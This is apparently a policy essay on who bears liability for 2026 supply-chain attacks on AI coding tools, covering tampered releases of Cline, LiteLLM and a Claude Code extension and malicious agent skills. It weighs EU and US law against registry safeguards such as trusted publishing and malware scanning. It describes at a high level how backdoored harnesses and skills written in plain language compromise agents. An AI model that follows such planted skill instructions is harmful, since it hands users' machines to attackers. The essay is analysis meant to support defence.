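Cursor very probably did. It makes an installed editor and markets it under its own name, so it is a manufacturer. It also runs the marketplace, which the editor needs to install extensions in the usual way, so the marketplace is arguably part of the product. Malicious code reached the machines of people using that product. The guidance excludes update infrastructure, but that exclusion is for a company's internal systems, and users deal with the marketplace directly. The attacker had also entered services that Cursor's staff relied on and copied archived source code, which looks like interference with development even if the marketplace doesn't count as part of the product.

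Anthropic's position is less clear. It is the manufacturer of the real extension, and Article 14(5) doesn't specify whose systems the malicious code must pass through. A dangerous copy carrying Anthropic's name reached up to 5,000 people. If the article covers code that passed through someone else's systems, Anthropic had a severe incident affecting its product as soon as it learned of the attack.

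Anthropic probably didn't have to report the incident. Recital 68 ties severe incidents to the manufacturer's own processes, and nobody has found a fault in Anthropic's. Anthropic also didn't make the tampered copy. Under the guidance, someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer. Read literally, that makes the thief the manufacturer of the backdoored extension, though this reading has no practical use.

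A company in Anthropic's position could report voluntarily under Article 15. This would have been sensible, because a report takes little effort and it is a poor idea to argue about a recital while users have a backdoor on their machines. If someone other than the manufacturer reports a severe incident, the response team must tell the manufacturer, so a report from either company should have reached the other.

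Fireworks, whose leaked key began the break-in, sold Cursor a remote service and probably had no duty under Article 14. EU data protection law has separate reporting rules for the theft of customers' session records.

As of early December 2026, no report to an EU authority about the Cursor attack, and no enforcement action over it, appears to be public. Cursor said it had temporarily shut down the whole marketplace and got the attacker's server taken offline, among other steps, but didn't mention a regulator. This is weak evidence that Cursor didn't report the attack, because the EU reporting platform keeps reports confidential. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due by September 2028 and will go to a group of national authorities.

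### Fines, consumers and the wait until December 2027

A manufacturer that breaches Annex I, Article 13 or Article 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €600 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €250 million. Authorities must consider the seriousness of the breach and the company's size. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, though the 2024 text is clumsy here, because the exemption refers to paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64 and the fine is in paragraph 2.

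Cursor's size could be disputed, because the percentage applies to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law usually includes the parent company. If authorities read it the same way here, the ceiling would depend on SpaceX's turnover as well as Cursor's. SpaceX hasn't kept the brands clearly separate. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese version of its security notice, assured readers that Grok and "other SpaceXSI products" were unaffected.

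But these fines may not be available yet. Under Article 71, only Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products apply early. The rest of the Act, including Article 64 on fines, applies from 11 December 2027. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that ignored its reporting duty this autumn broke the law without risking a fine under the Act. National laws may impose their own penalties sooner.

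The same delay affects Article 65, which lets consumer groups and other approved bodies bring representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many people. These lawsuits can seek an order to stop a breach, or compensation where another law entitles consumers to it. They will help few victims of a backdoored coding agent, because the Act defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes developers at work.

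Products already on the market in December 2027 come under the remaining rules only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. Harnesses change so often that most will probably meet that condition soon, for instance by gaining a new ability that increases the security risk. Even then, according to Orrick, the guidance doesn't require the maker to bring an entire older product into compliance, so parts of today's harnesses could stay outside the rules for years.

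### The overlap with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has cybersecurity rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. To avoid duplication, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk system as complying with those rules if it meets Annex I and its maker declares the necessary level of protection. The maker's risk assessment should also consider attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the data that a model learns from.

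An ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so its maker would follow the Cyber Resilience Act alone on these points. That could change if a company built the agent into a system for hiring or credit scoring. The Commission has indicated that it may issue guidance on how the two laws fit together.

The AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under it but that future ones may not be. A backdoored harness fits this duty even less well, because the duty concerns serious harm caused by an AI system, such as injury or major damage to property, and in the Cursor attack the model was not at fault. The Cyber Resilience Act fits better because malicious code reaching users is enough to trigger its reporting duty.

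### Punishing process and compensating nobody

One objection is that the Act fines companies for poor process and gives victims nothing. Both points are largely true. A company with a thorough risk assessment and prompt updates might avoid a fine even if a skilled attacker backdoors its product, while a company that has never been attacked could be fined for having no vulnerability policy.

Punishing manufacturers for poor process rather than for damage seems reasonable for this kind of attack, because the harm depends so much on luck. If fines depended on damage, Cursor would benefit from the faulty code in the Claude Code backdoor. Most of the failures behind the 2026 attacks were also failures of process, such as a key that nobody revoked or an approval rule that someone relaxed.

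A more serious worry is that companies will produce the paperwork without securing their products. Most will assess themselves, and an authority reading the file years later will see what the company wrote. On paper, LiteLLM's list of keys to revoke and its release approvals would both have looked fine.

The Cyber Resilience Act deliberately does not provide for compensation. Recital 31 leaves that to the Product Liability Directive, a separate EU law that imposes strict liability on the makers of defective products.

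### AI agents that find flaws

Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the security company Alias Robotics, objects more broadly that the Act depends on assumptions that AI has already overturned. He writes about AI agents that search for flaws in other products, so his argument would apply even if none of the regulated products contained AI.

He says the Act assumes that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale, that attacks are rare enough to notice, and that fixes can keep up with discoveries. In his view the Act can still work if the first assumption fails. If AI agents find thousands of flaws, regulators can ask whether the manufacturer fixed the most dangerous ones first and documented its reasons. He thinks the Act cannot work if the other three fail. A product could pass every check and become easy to attack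 a week later, even though nobody had changed it, because a new tool had made an old flaw easy to find.

His main evidence is a dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. The median time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. He also cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, at about $152 per task.

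He acknowledges that the dataset includes only flaws that attackers exploited, which are under 1% of the total, and that the zero is partly a result of rounding to whole days. Most of the fall came before AI agents were capable enough to cause it. The EU's own vulnerability database shows a similar fall, but 99.8% of its entries also appear in a US catalogue, so it is hardly independent evidence. The trend still looks solid, and attackers have no reason to slow down as AI tools improve.

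The conclusion that the Act breaks is less convincing, because Mayoral-Vilches treats compliance as a snapshot taken when a product goes on sale. That fairly describes the rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities, but other duties continue after the sale. Manufacturers must keep their risk assessments up to date during the support period, fix new flaws without delay and correct a product that they have reason to believe no longer complies. According to Orrick, under the Commission's guidance manufacturers can't just repeat the same tests but must review them as new threats appear. These duties may still prove too slow.

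The argument also applies less to backdoors than to accidental flaws. Mayoral-Vilches describes Article 14 as requiring reports only of actively exploited vulnerabilities. That description omits severe incidents, the category that covers tampered releases. A malicious release is a discrete event that people can notice, and in 2026 they did so within hours. The attackers mostly got in with stolen credentials, so faster patching wouldn't have stopped them. AI could still make these attacks worse by finding leaked credentials sooner. LiteLLM's master key sat unused for more than four months after it leaked, and other companies may have less time.

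As a remedy, Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous compliance, in which an AI agent keeps testing and defending a product as long as people use it. He reports that such a defender cut an attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Alias Robotics makes the defender, and the tests didn't involve software releases. He concedes that a defending agent gives attackers something new to attack. LiteLLM's October compromise, which began on its internal agent platform, is an example of that risk.

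## The view that makers should pay damages: product liability for software

A fine under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to the state, so a user gets nothing from it when a backdoored agent deletes their files. Strict liability would make the agent's maker compensate the user, even if the user couldn't prove that the maker was careless.

Much of the case for product liability is about who holds the evidence. The user can see that files are missing, but the proof of carelessness is in the maker's logs and credential records. LiteLLM admitted that it had left a leaked master key active for months, and most victims would never have found that out themselves. Makers can also spread the cost. A maker with a million subscribers could cover $1 million of claims by charging each a dollar more, or it could buy insurance. Without liability, a user who loses ten years of photographs bears the loss alone.

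An obvious objection is that the maker of a backdoored agent is a victim too, of a kind of sabotage that makers of ordinary goods like toasters rarely face. Strict liability also holds a careful maker liable just as it does a careless one. Supporters answer that makers pay only when a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. That test protects a company whose agent has a minor bug, but not one whose agent contains a backdoor, because nobody expects an agent to let a stranger into the machine. Strict liability is therefore especially hard on makers in these cases.

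### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. In its second recital, EU lawmakers call liability without fault "the sole means" of adequately dealing with the risks of modern production. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither law until a correction in May closed the gap. The attacks on Cline, LiteLLM and Cursor all happened too early for the new law to apply. A harness already on sale when the new law starts to apply probably stays under the old one until its maker substantially modifies it.

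Lawyers argued for years over whether software was a product under the old law. Article 4 of the new law explicitly includes it. Under Recital 13, software is covered whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, which avoids the uncertainty about remote processing under the Cyber Resilience Act. The recital also treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A free harness counts as a product if its maker supplies it in the course of business.

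Neither information nor "the mere source code of software" counts as a product. This could matter for skills that consist only of plain-language instructions. Such a skill is a text file, much like an e-book, but an agent may follow its instructions as faithfully as a computer runs a program.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, and under Recital 32 a security weakness can make a product defective. Warnings alone don't stop an unsafe product from being defective, so a note in the documentation about compromised updates wouldn't protect its maker. A tampered harness that installs an attacker's login key is plainly defective. It is less clear whether a clean harness is defective because it installs updates without checking where they came from.

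### Updates, and releases published by a thief

Article 11 keeps the traditional defence that a defect arose only after the product left the maker's hands, but not where the defect comes from software or updates within the maker's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can update it. If a harness is safe in January and its maker ships a dangerous update in April, the maker can't avoid liability by showing that the January version was safe.

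Under Article 13, the maker of a defective product owes the full amount even if someone else, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product, also contributed to the damage. The victim's own fault can reduce the payment, and Recital 55 gives the example of negligently failing to install an update. A maker might raise that argument against a user who waits a week before updating as a precaution against backdoors, although a week's delay hardly looks negligent.

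The 2026 attackers, however, mostly used stolen credentials to publish their own releases. A maker isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, and Recital 49 extends this to cases where someone else "caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against their will". That describes the Cline attack rather well. If courts read the exemption broadly, it would excuse makers in most attacks of this kind.

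A victim could respond that the product is Cline itself, which its makers had put on the market long before, and that the malicious release was only an update. The makers would reply that an update is within their control only if they supplied it or agreed to its supply, and that they did not agree to a theft. The victim could also argue that the earlier, clean version was already defective, because its updater would install whatever the registry served. If so, the thief merely exploited an existing weakness, and the maker has to pay. This second argument should work better against a harness that updates itself than against one that the user installs by typing a command.

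No court has yet had the chance to decide between these readings. The wording favours makers, but the Directive's aim of protecting consumers favours a narrow exemption, especially where the maker's own systems published the release. In October LiteLLM's pipeline built and signed the malicious version, so it would be strange to treat that release like stolen goods.

If the Directive had applied to the tampered Claude Code extension, Anthropic would have had a simpler defence than Cursor. Anthropic didn't make or supply that copy, or authorise anyone to put its name on it. Cursor would have been more exposed because it makes the editor and supplied the extension from its own cache. Under Recital 50, if a maker presents a smart television as including a video app, it is liable for defects in the app even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website. Under Recital 18, merely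 allowing other companies' add-ons or recommending some brands isn't enough, but Cursor supplied the extension itself. It could still argue that it never agreed to supply the tampered file. The victim's best answer would be that the editor itself was defective, because it never compared the file's fingerprint with that of the copy on Open VSX.

#### Components

When a harness contains a defective component, the harness maker and the component's manufacturer are jointly liable. If a company had shipped a harness containing the March version of LiteLLM, a consumer could have sued that company without tracing the fault to LiteLLM. The company could then have tried to recover the money from its supplier, unless the supplier was a small software business and the company had waived this right by contract. Trivy, which ran only during LiteLLM's build, probably falls outside these rules.

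### Proving the case

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes each step easier. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. Under Recital 42, this can include new documents the maker has to compile from its records. In a case like Cursor's, a claimant could ask which credentials allowed changes to the marketplace cache and when they were last used.

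This is a considerable change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client note from the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Belgium's government accepts that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. It also warns companies that in many EU countries their correspondence with in-house lawyers isn't protected from disclosure.

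The court presumes that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose evidence, if the product obviously malfunctions, or if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The maker can try to rebut this presumption. From December 2027 those rules should include the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, so a maker that neglects them may be fined and may also be easier to sue.

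With a backdoor, the defect is usually easy to prove, but its link to the damage may not be. If someone's files vanish three weeks after a tampered extension was on the machine, the maker will suggest that different malware was responsible. Under Article 10, the court presumes the link if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect was a likely cause.

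### Who can claim, and for what

These advantages are of little use to most developers. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Self-employed developers can therefore claim, but the Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

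The table applies these rules to losses that a backdoored agent might cause, assuming that the victim can prove the rest of the case.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company pays its staff to replace stolen credentials | No | Companies can't claim |
| A freelancer loses a client's files | No | The data are for work |
| A freelancer has to replace a damaged laptop used for work and private life | Yes | The laptop isn't exclusively for work |
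| A parent loses family photographs and has no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovery | The data are private |
| A parent loses the same photographs but can restore them free of charge | Probably not | There is no material loss |
| A thief copies private messages | Not by itself | A leak doesn't destroy data, though data protection law may help |
| A thief runs up a bill with a stolen key | Probably not | The loss is purely financial |
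| A tampered agent switches off the heating and the pipes burst | Yes | The damage is to a home |

Even if the Directive had applied to the October attack, most of the people affected would have had nothing to claim for. Most people who install a coding agent in an editor do so for work, and the tampered Claude Code extension exposed their machines but, as far as anyone has reported, destroyed nothing. The March version of LiteLLM stole credentials, and the Directive also leaves credential theft to other laws.

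A consumer with a personal agent is in a much better position. The agent might handle family photographs, private email and home appliances, so a backdoor in it could easily cause damage that the Directive covers. The user can also claim for minor property damage, because the old €500 threshold has gone (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The maker's terms of service can't exclude or limit its liability. But the most likely harm is probably still stolen money or private information, and the consumer would have to use other laws to claim for those losses.

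Governments can't simply widen the Directive, because it bars them from offering more protection as well as less. Developers and companies can still bring any claims they have in contract or negligence, but those claims face the usual disclaimers and problems of proof.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

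Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government promulgated it on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December its government had not put a bill to parliament. Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more than four states may be ready.

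In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company, though courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as that law's wording allows. A Spanish consumer who loses files to a backdoored agent in January may therefore have to argue that software is a product, which a German consumer would not need to do.

National laws will still differ after every state has acted. Finland, for instance, doesn't let makers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence would rarely help the maker of backdoored software anyway, given how quickly outsiders spotted the malicious Cline release.

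### The AI liability law that never arrived

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have made it easier for companies and individuals to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, mainly by letting courts presume a link between the fault and what the AI system did. But it would have done little for victims of a backdoored harness, because the damage comes from code that a thief added and not from the model's decisions.

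The two directives are easy to confuse. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay on American law, states that the EU's product liability rules don't apply to AI systems, but Recital 13 of the product liability directive includes them by name. The EU dropped only the other directive, which covered fault.

Some members of the European Parliament want them back. In a debate on 22 October, which Stanciuc also reports, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should have to pay for the damage their products cause, just as the maker of an exploding phone charger does. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act was enough. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development too. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says that European businesses aren't fully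 protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The Product Liability Directive doesn't fill that gap, because it excludes companies' losses and covers only products put on the market or into commercial use in the EU.

### The American debate

Software makers in the United States face less risk of liability. *Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) describes software as almost entirely exempt from the usual liability rules. It attributes this to fear that lawsuits would cripple innovation, to the economic loss rule, and to contracts in which vendors disclaim responsibility. Hyperdimensional puts it less strongly, noting that no statute gives software makers a general exemption. Tort law therefore applies to them in principle, and courts may be able to start using it without a new law.

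The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes, promised to work with Congress on legislation to make vendors liable for insecure software. The law would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards for high-risk uses. Companies that developed their software securely would have received a "safe harbor", meaning protection from lawsuits. Congress passed no such law before the administration ended in January 2025.

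The proposal did renew interest in an old debate. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank, surveyed 123 articles on the subject. A few authors favour something close to the European approach. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma considers product liability a better foundation than negligence. Several of the best-known American proposals instead set a standard of conduct and protect companies that meet it.

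#### Standards with a safe harbour

Bambauer and Teplinsky would judge software makers by reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence. Applying that test case by case is slow and produces mistakes, so they add two lists. A company that follows a listed best practice, such as using strong encryption for sensitive data, would be immune from claims about that feature. A company that commits a listed worst practice, such as building in an administrator password that nobody can change, would automatically be liable. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would revise both lists every year. Makers of older software would have three years before the worst-practice list applied to them.

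Bambauer and Teplinsky recognize the main risk, which is that companies may do only what the immunity list requires. The list therefore has to be demanding, and somebody has to check compliance. They would initially let companies choose between certifying themselves and paying for an outside audit, hoping that customers would trust audited companies more. That seems optimistic, since few users could judge either a self-certification or an audit.

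Dempsey argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that every route to liability raises the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He thinks existing guidelines for secure development can't answer it because they describe process, not results. He proposes a minimum standard for the product itself, based on a public list of common software weaknesses. Above that minimum, a court would look for defects. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, makers with a good development process would have a safe harbour for flaws that are hard to detect.

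These designs suit accidental flaws better than backdoored releases. Both draw on the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue mostly of mistakes in design and code. LiteLLM's October failures, such as the unrevoked key, weren't flaws in the software that customers installed. The catalogue has an entry for embedded malicious code, but automatic liability for that would amount to strict liability, because a company that had taken every listed precaution would still have to pay.

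Lists could work for backdoors if they covered how companies publish software. A worst practice might be leaving a publishing credential active for more than a day after learning it had leaked. Immunity that applies one issue at a time, as Bambauer and Teplinsky propose, would also give sensible results. LiteLLM could have claimed protection for the short-lived publishing credentials it adopted after March, but not for the master key it forgot to revoke.

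Critics doubt that lawsuits are the right tool. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agrees that responsibility should move away from end users, but would rather have vendors disclose how they develop their software. Pugh, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, supports secure software but fears that people would exploit a vague law for money. That worry is fair if the law sets only a general test of reasonable care, and the lists are mainly meant to make the test less vague.

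#### How much to pay

*The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) says most American proposals neglect what happens once a court finds a maker liable. One bad release can reach thousands of customers within hours. If 10,000 of them each spend $20,000 cleaning up, the total is $200 million, enough to bankrupt most start-ups and leave many victims unpaid.

Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest capping what small companies owe, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure. They argue that a company has a reason to avoid mistakes even if it doesn't face their full cost. The EU prohibits caps and instead limits what makers owe by not letting businesses claim damages. Under the Directive, a small European harness maker owes a consumer the full cost of a flooded house but nothing for the clean-up costs of 10,000 companies.

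#### The AI LEAD Act and federal preemption

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defects such as unsafe design or inadequate warnings. The bill might not help the victim of a backdoored harness, because the developer could argue that the AI system worked as intended and that ordinary malicious code caused the harm.

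In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to override them. The effect on backdoor cases would depend on the wording of any such legislation. If it overrode only laws written for AI, it would not affect ordinary negligence and product liability law, which most victims of a backdoored agent would rely on.

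## The view that the registry should answer

Suing the maker doesn't help a victim when the maker is a criminal using a false name. Anyone who installed one of the malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace was in that position. The only other party they could blame was the marketplace, which had let strangers publish without review.

The case against registries also applies when an attacker publishes with stolen credentials. A registry receives every upload, knows how a project published its earlier versions, and can hold, refuse or withdraw a release. One change by the registry protects everybody, whereas LiteLLM's warnings had to reach companies that didn't know they used LiteLLM. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, a post on a site that documents malicious packages, argues that users take their own precautions only because registries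 pass on whatever they receive. A registry's speed also affects how many people download a malicious release. PyPI took 72 minutes to quarantine the malicious LiteLLM versions after the first report in March. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 of the 119,000 happened in that time.

GitHub is the most natural target. It owns npm, hosts the code of many projects that publish there, and runs the machines that build much of that code. Its parent company, Microsoft, runs the main marketplace for extensions to the VS Code editor.

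### What a registry can do

A second login factor, such as a phone code or a hardware key, stops a thief who has only a password but not one who has stolen a publishing token, because tokens let a build server publish with nobody present. npm has been closing this gap since a self-spreading worm infected its packages in 2025. eSecurity Planet's *Wormable Malware Triggers GitHub’s Push for Stronger npm Security* reports that GitHub removed more than 500 packages and announced that tokens would expire after seven days. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a further step, a queue in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. The thief who stole Cline's token could have put version 2.3.0 in that queue but couldn't have released it.

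Projects have to opt in to the queue, but GitHub is pushing them towards it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that tokens that skip the second factor would lose the ability to publish directly. npm also freezes the most important accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code (InfoQ, 2026).

Trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after March, removes the need for a stored token. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow (an automated script on GitHub's build service) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed proof of identity, which the registry exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. Trusted publishing would probably have prevented LiteLLM's March attack.

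Packages that use trusted publishing also carry provenance attestations, so a release that suddenly lacks them is suspicious. GitHub acknowledged in *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* (April 2026) that outsiders investigate when a package stops using trusted publishing, because a thief may have made the change. Cline's malicious release had shown the same change two months earlier. npm had the data and could have held the release until the maintainers confirmed it. This seems the hardest to answer of all the criticisms of registries over the 2026 attacks.

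Delays work because other people usually find malicious releases within hours. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a new version, and PyPI refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). Zorz (2026) reported in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* that companies can also buy a filter that blocks brand-new npm versions. If a registry made everyone wait, it would lose some warnings that come from users who install early. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the Cline release without relying on victims, but the LiteLLM compromise was discovered in March because a user's computer crashed.

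npm has also changed what happens on the user's machine. Its version 12 stopped running installation scripts by default, one of several changes that Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, set out. Cline's attacker had added nothing except an installation script. Since July npm has also scanned new versions before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it.

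These controls can't help if someone alters the file after publication. To detect the change, the installing program has to compare the file's fingerprint with one from the publisher or the original registry.

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each control would have stopped the attacks on AI tools if the registry had required it.

| Control | Cline, February | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Claude Code extension, October |
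|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer approves each release with a second factor | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Trusted publishing, with no stored tokens | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Holding releases that lack their usual attestation | Yes | No | No | No |
| A one-day wait before anyone can install | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Installation scripts off by default | Yes | No | No | No |
| Malware scan before release | Doubtful | Probably | Perhaps | No |
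| Fingerprint check at delivery | No | No | No | Yes |

The scan might have missed Cline's release because the script installed a legitimate program. On the available evidence, npm could have stopped the Cline attack in several ways, but only Cursor could have added the check needed to stop the tampered extension.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web applications. The worm inside them spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI lab Mistral. All of TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), an analysis from the project behind the SLSA specification, the attackers submitted a contribution that poisoned a cache, and TanStack's release workflow later read from it. Their code then took the workflow's short-lived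 identity from the build machine's memory and published with it. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, because the packages had come from there.

npm's attestations reach the second of SLSA's build levels, which ties a package to its source and its build service. The third level also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing identity out of their reach. A service that met it would have blocked this attack. GitHub supplied the build service, so some of the fault is GitHub's. But TanStack's maintainers had let a workflow run outsiders' code with the project's own permissions, a well-known mistake.

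Both workflow runs that published malware failed because TanStack's own tests caught a problem, but by then the packages were already out. SLSA's analysis suggests an alert for packages that come from failed runs, which would have revealed the attack within minutes. GitHub runs both the build service and npm, so it could add this alert for every project.

Other attackers exploited the same trust. Three weeks after TanStack, more than 30 malicious npm packages from the software company Red Hat also passed every check. According to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), npm had checked the name of the workflow file but not which branch (a parallel copy of the code) it was on. The attestations correctly recorded a throwaway branch, but nobody looked at that record. In September the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised package with valid attestations,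 according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026).

The flaw that Bloom Security disclosed in October was in npm itself. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, although GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the signed identity. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid attestations. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them, according to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. It's unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

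GitHub confirmed Bloom's report on 9 June and announced a fix on 2 October. Bloom says GitHub didn't answer six follow-up messages after 8 July. The general danger of recycled repository names was known earlier. BoostSecurity, another security firm, dates its first disclosure to February 2025. A victim arguing negligence could cite these dates, since they suggest that GitHub had time to act.

### What vetting misses

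npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code, according to GitHub. It was already scanning every version before July, but only after publication, and a person confirmed each finding before npm acted. GitHub's reason for caution is that if the scanner wrongly flagged even 1% of packages, it would disrupt about 300 honest releases every day.

OpenSourceMalware welcomes the earlier scan but expects it to catch mainly crude or familiar malware, noting that several worms spread while npm was scanning everything. It also sees a contradiction between human review and a five-minute wait, but five minutes is the typical delay and npm can hold a suspicious package for longer, so the two may be compatible. Its stronger point is that GitHub hasn't published a catch rate. Without one, nobody outside GitHub can tell whether npm's vetting is good, and a court would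 have trouble deciding whether it was reasonable.

Skills are harder to vet than packages, because a skill can do harm through ordinary sentences. Bhardwaj collects the main studies. Koi Security's count of malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace rose from 341 to 824 by mid-February, as the marketplace grew past 10,700 skills. Another study scanned 42,447 skills on several registries and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability is an accidental weakness, not a backdoor, and about 13% of the scanner's flags were false alarms. Researchers who built thousands of malicious agent tools found that VirusTotal, a widely used malware checker, missed most of them.

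Bhardwaj's own scanner, SkillFortify, did better on a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms and, judging by its score, missed about 20 of the malicious skills. But 270 harmless skills are too few to show that it would work at npm's scale. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate, the figure that worries GitHub, would raise no false alarms on them about one time in fifteen.

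### Hosts and distributors under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on distributors as well as manufacturers, but most registries are probably neither. Under recital 20, which Prighter's *Recital 20* reproduces, merely hosting software on an open repository, including through a package manager, doesn't count as making it available on the market. An operator becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity.

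A marketplace inside an editor is a harder case. Cursor's marketplace is arguably part of its product, despite the Commission's exclusion for update systems, because the marketplace mostly delivers other companies' software and people use the editor partly to find and install extensions. If regulators agree, the marketplace must meet the security requirements for products.

If they disagree, Cursor could still be a distributor. Recital 20 protects "the sole act of hosting", but Cursor also chose Open VSX as its source, copied the extensions to its own cache and supplied them to users of a commercial editor. According to Orrick, the guidance counts each later download of a product as making it available again, so a distributor's duties continue after the first download.

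These duties, which apply from December 2027, would not have helped much in October. Under Article 20, a distributor must check that a product has the CE mark and the required documents, and must stop supplying it if there is reason to think that it breaks the rules. According to the text on Springlex, the distributor must also tell users if it learns that the manufacturer has closed and can't meet its obligations. The article doesn't specifically require a malware scan or a fingerprint check. The tampered extension carried Anthropic's genuine identifier and might have passed a paperwork check. The article would matter more for a marketplace that kept serving an extension after users reported a backdoor.

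A poisoned code editor extension can do serious harm. In May 2026 attackers used one for VS Code to breach GitHub, according to *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026). The extension had 2.2 million installs, though that figure doesn't show how many people received the poisoned version.

### Claims for damages in Europe

The Product Liability Directive gives consumers a narrow claim against online platforms where they can make contracts with traders. Article 8 sets two conditions. The platform must have presented the product in a way that would make an average consumer think the platform, or someone under its control, was supplying it. It must also have failed, within a month of the consumer's request, to name a liable company in the EU or whoever supplied it with the product.

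Suppose a marketplace puts its own "official" badge on a skill that wipes a family's photographs, and the publisher is a stranger with a throwaway email address. If the skill counts as a product and the family got it through a contract with a trader, the marketplace could owe them compensation. A marketplace that listed the skill under the publisher's name, without a badge, probably wouldn't. Ordinary package registries are unlikely to be liable under the clause, since few consumers make contracts there. An editor company that qualifies as a distributor can be liable even if it didn't present the skill misleadingly, but it too can avoid liability by naming its supplier in time.

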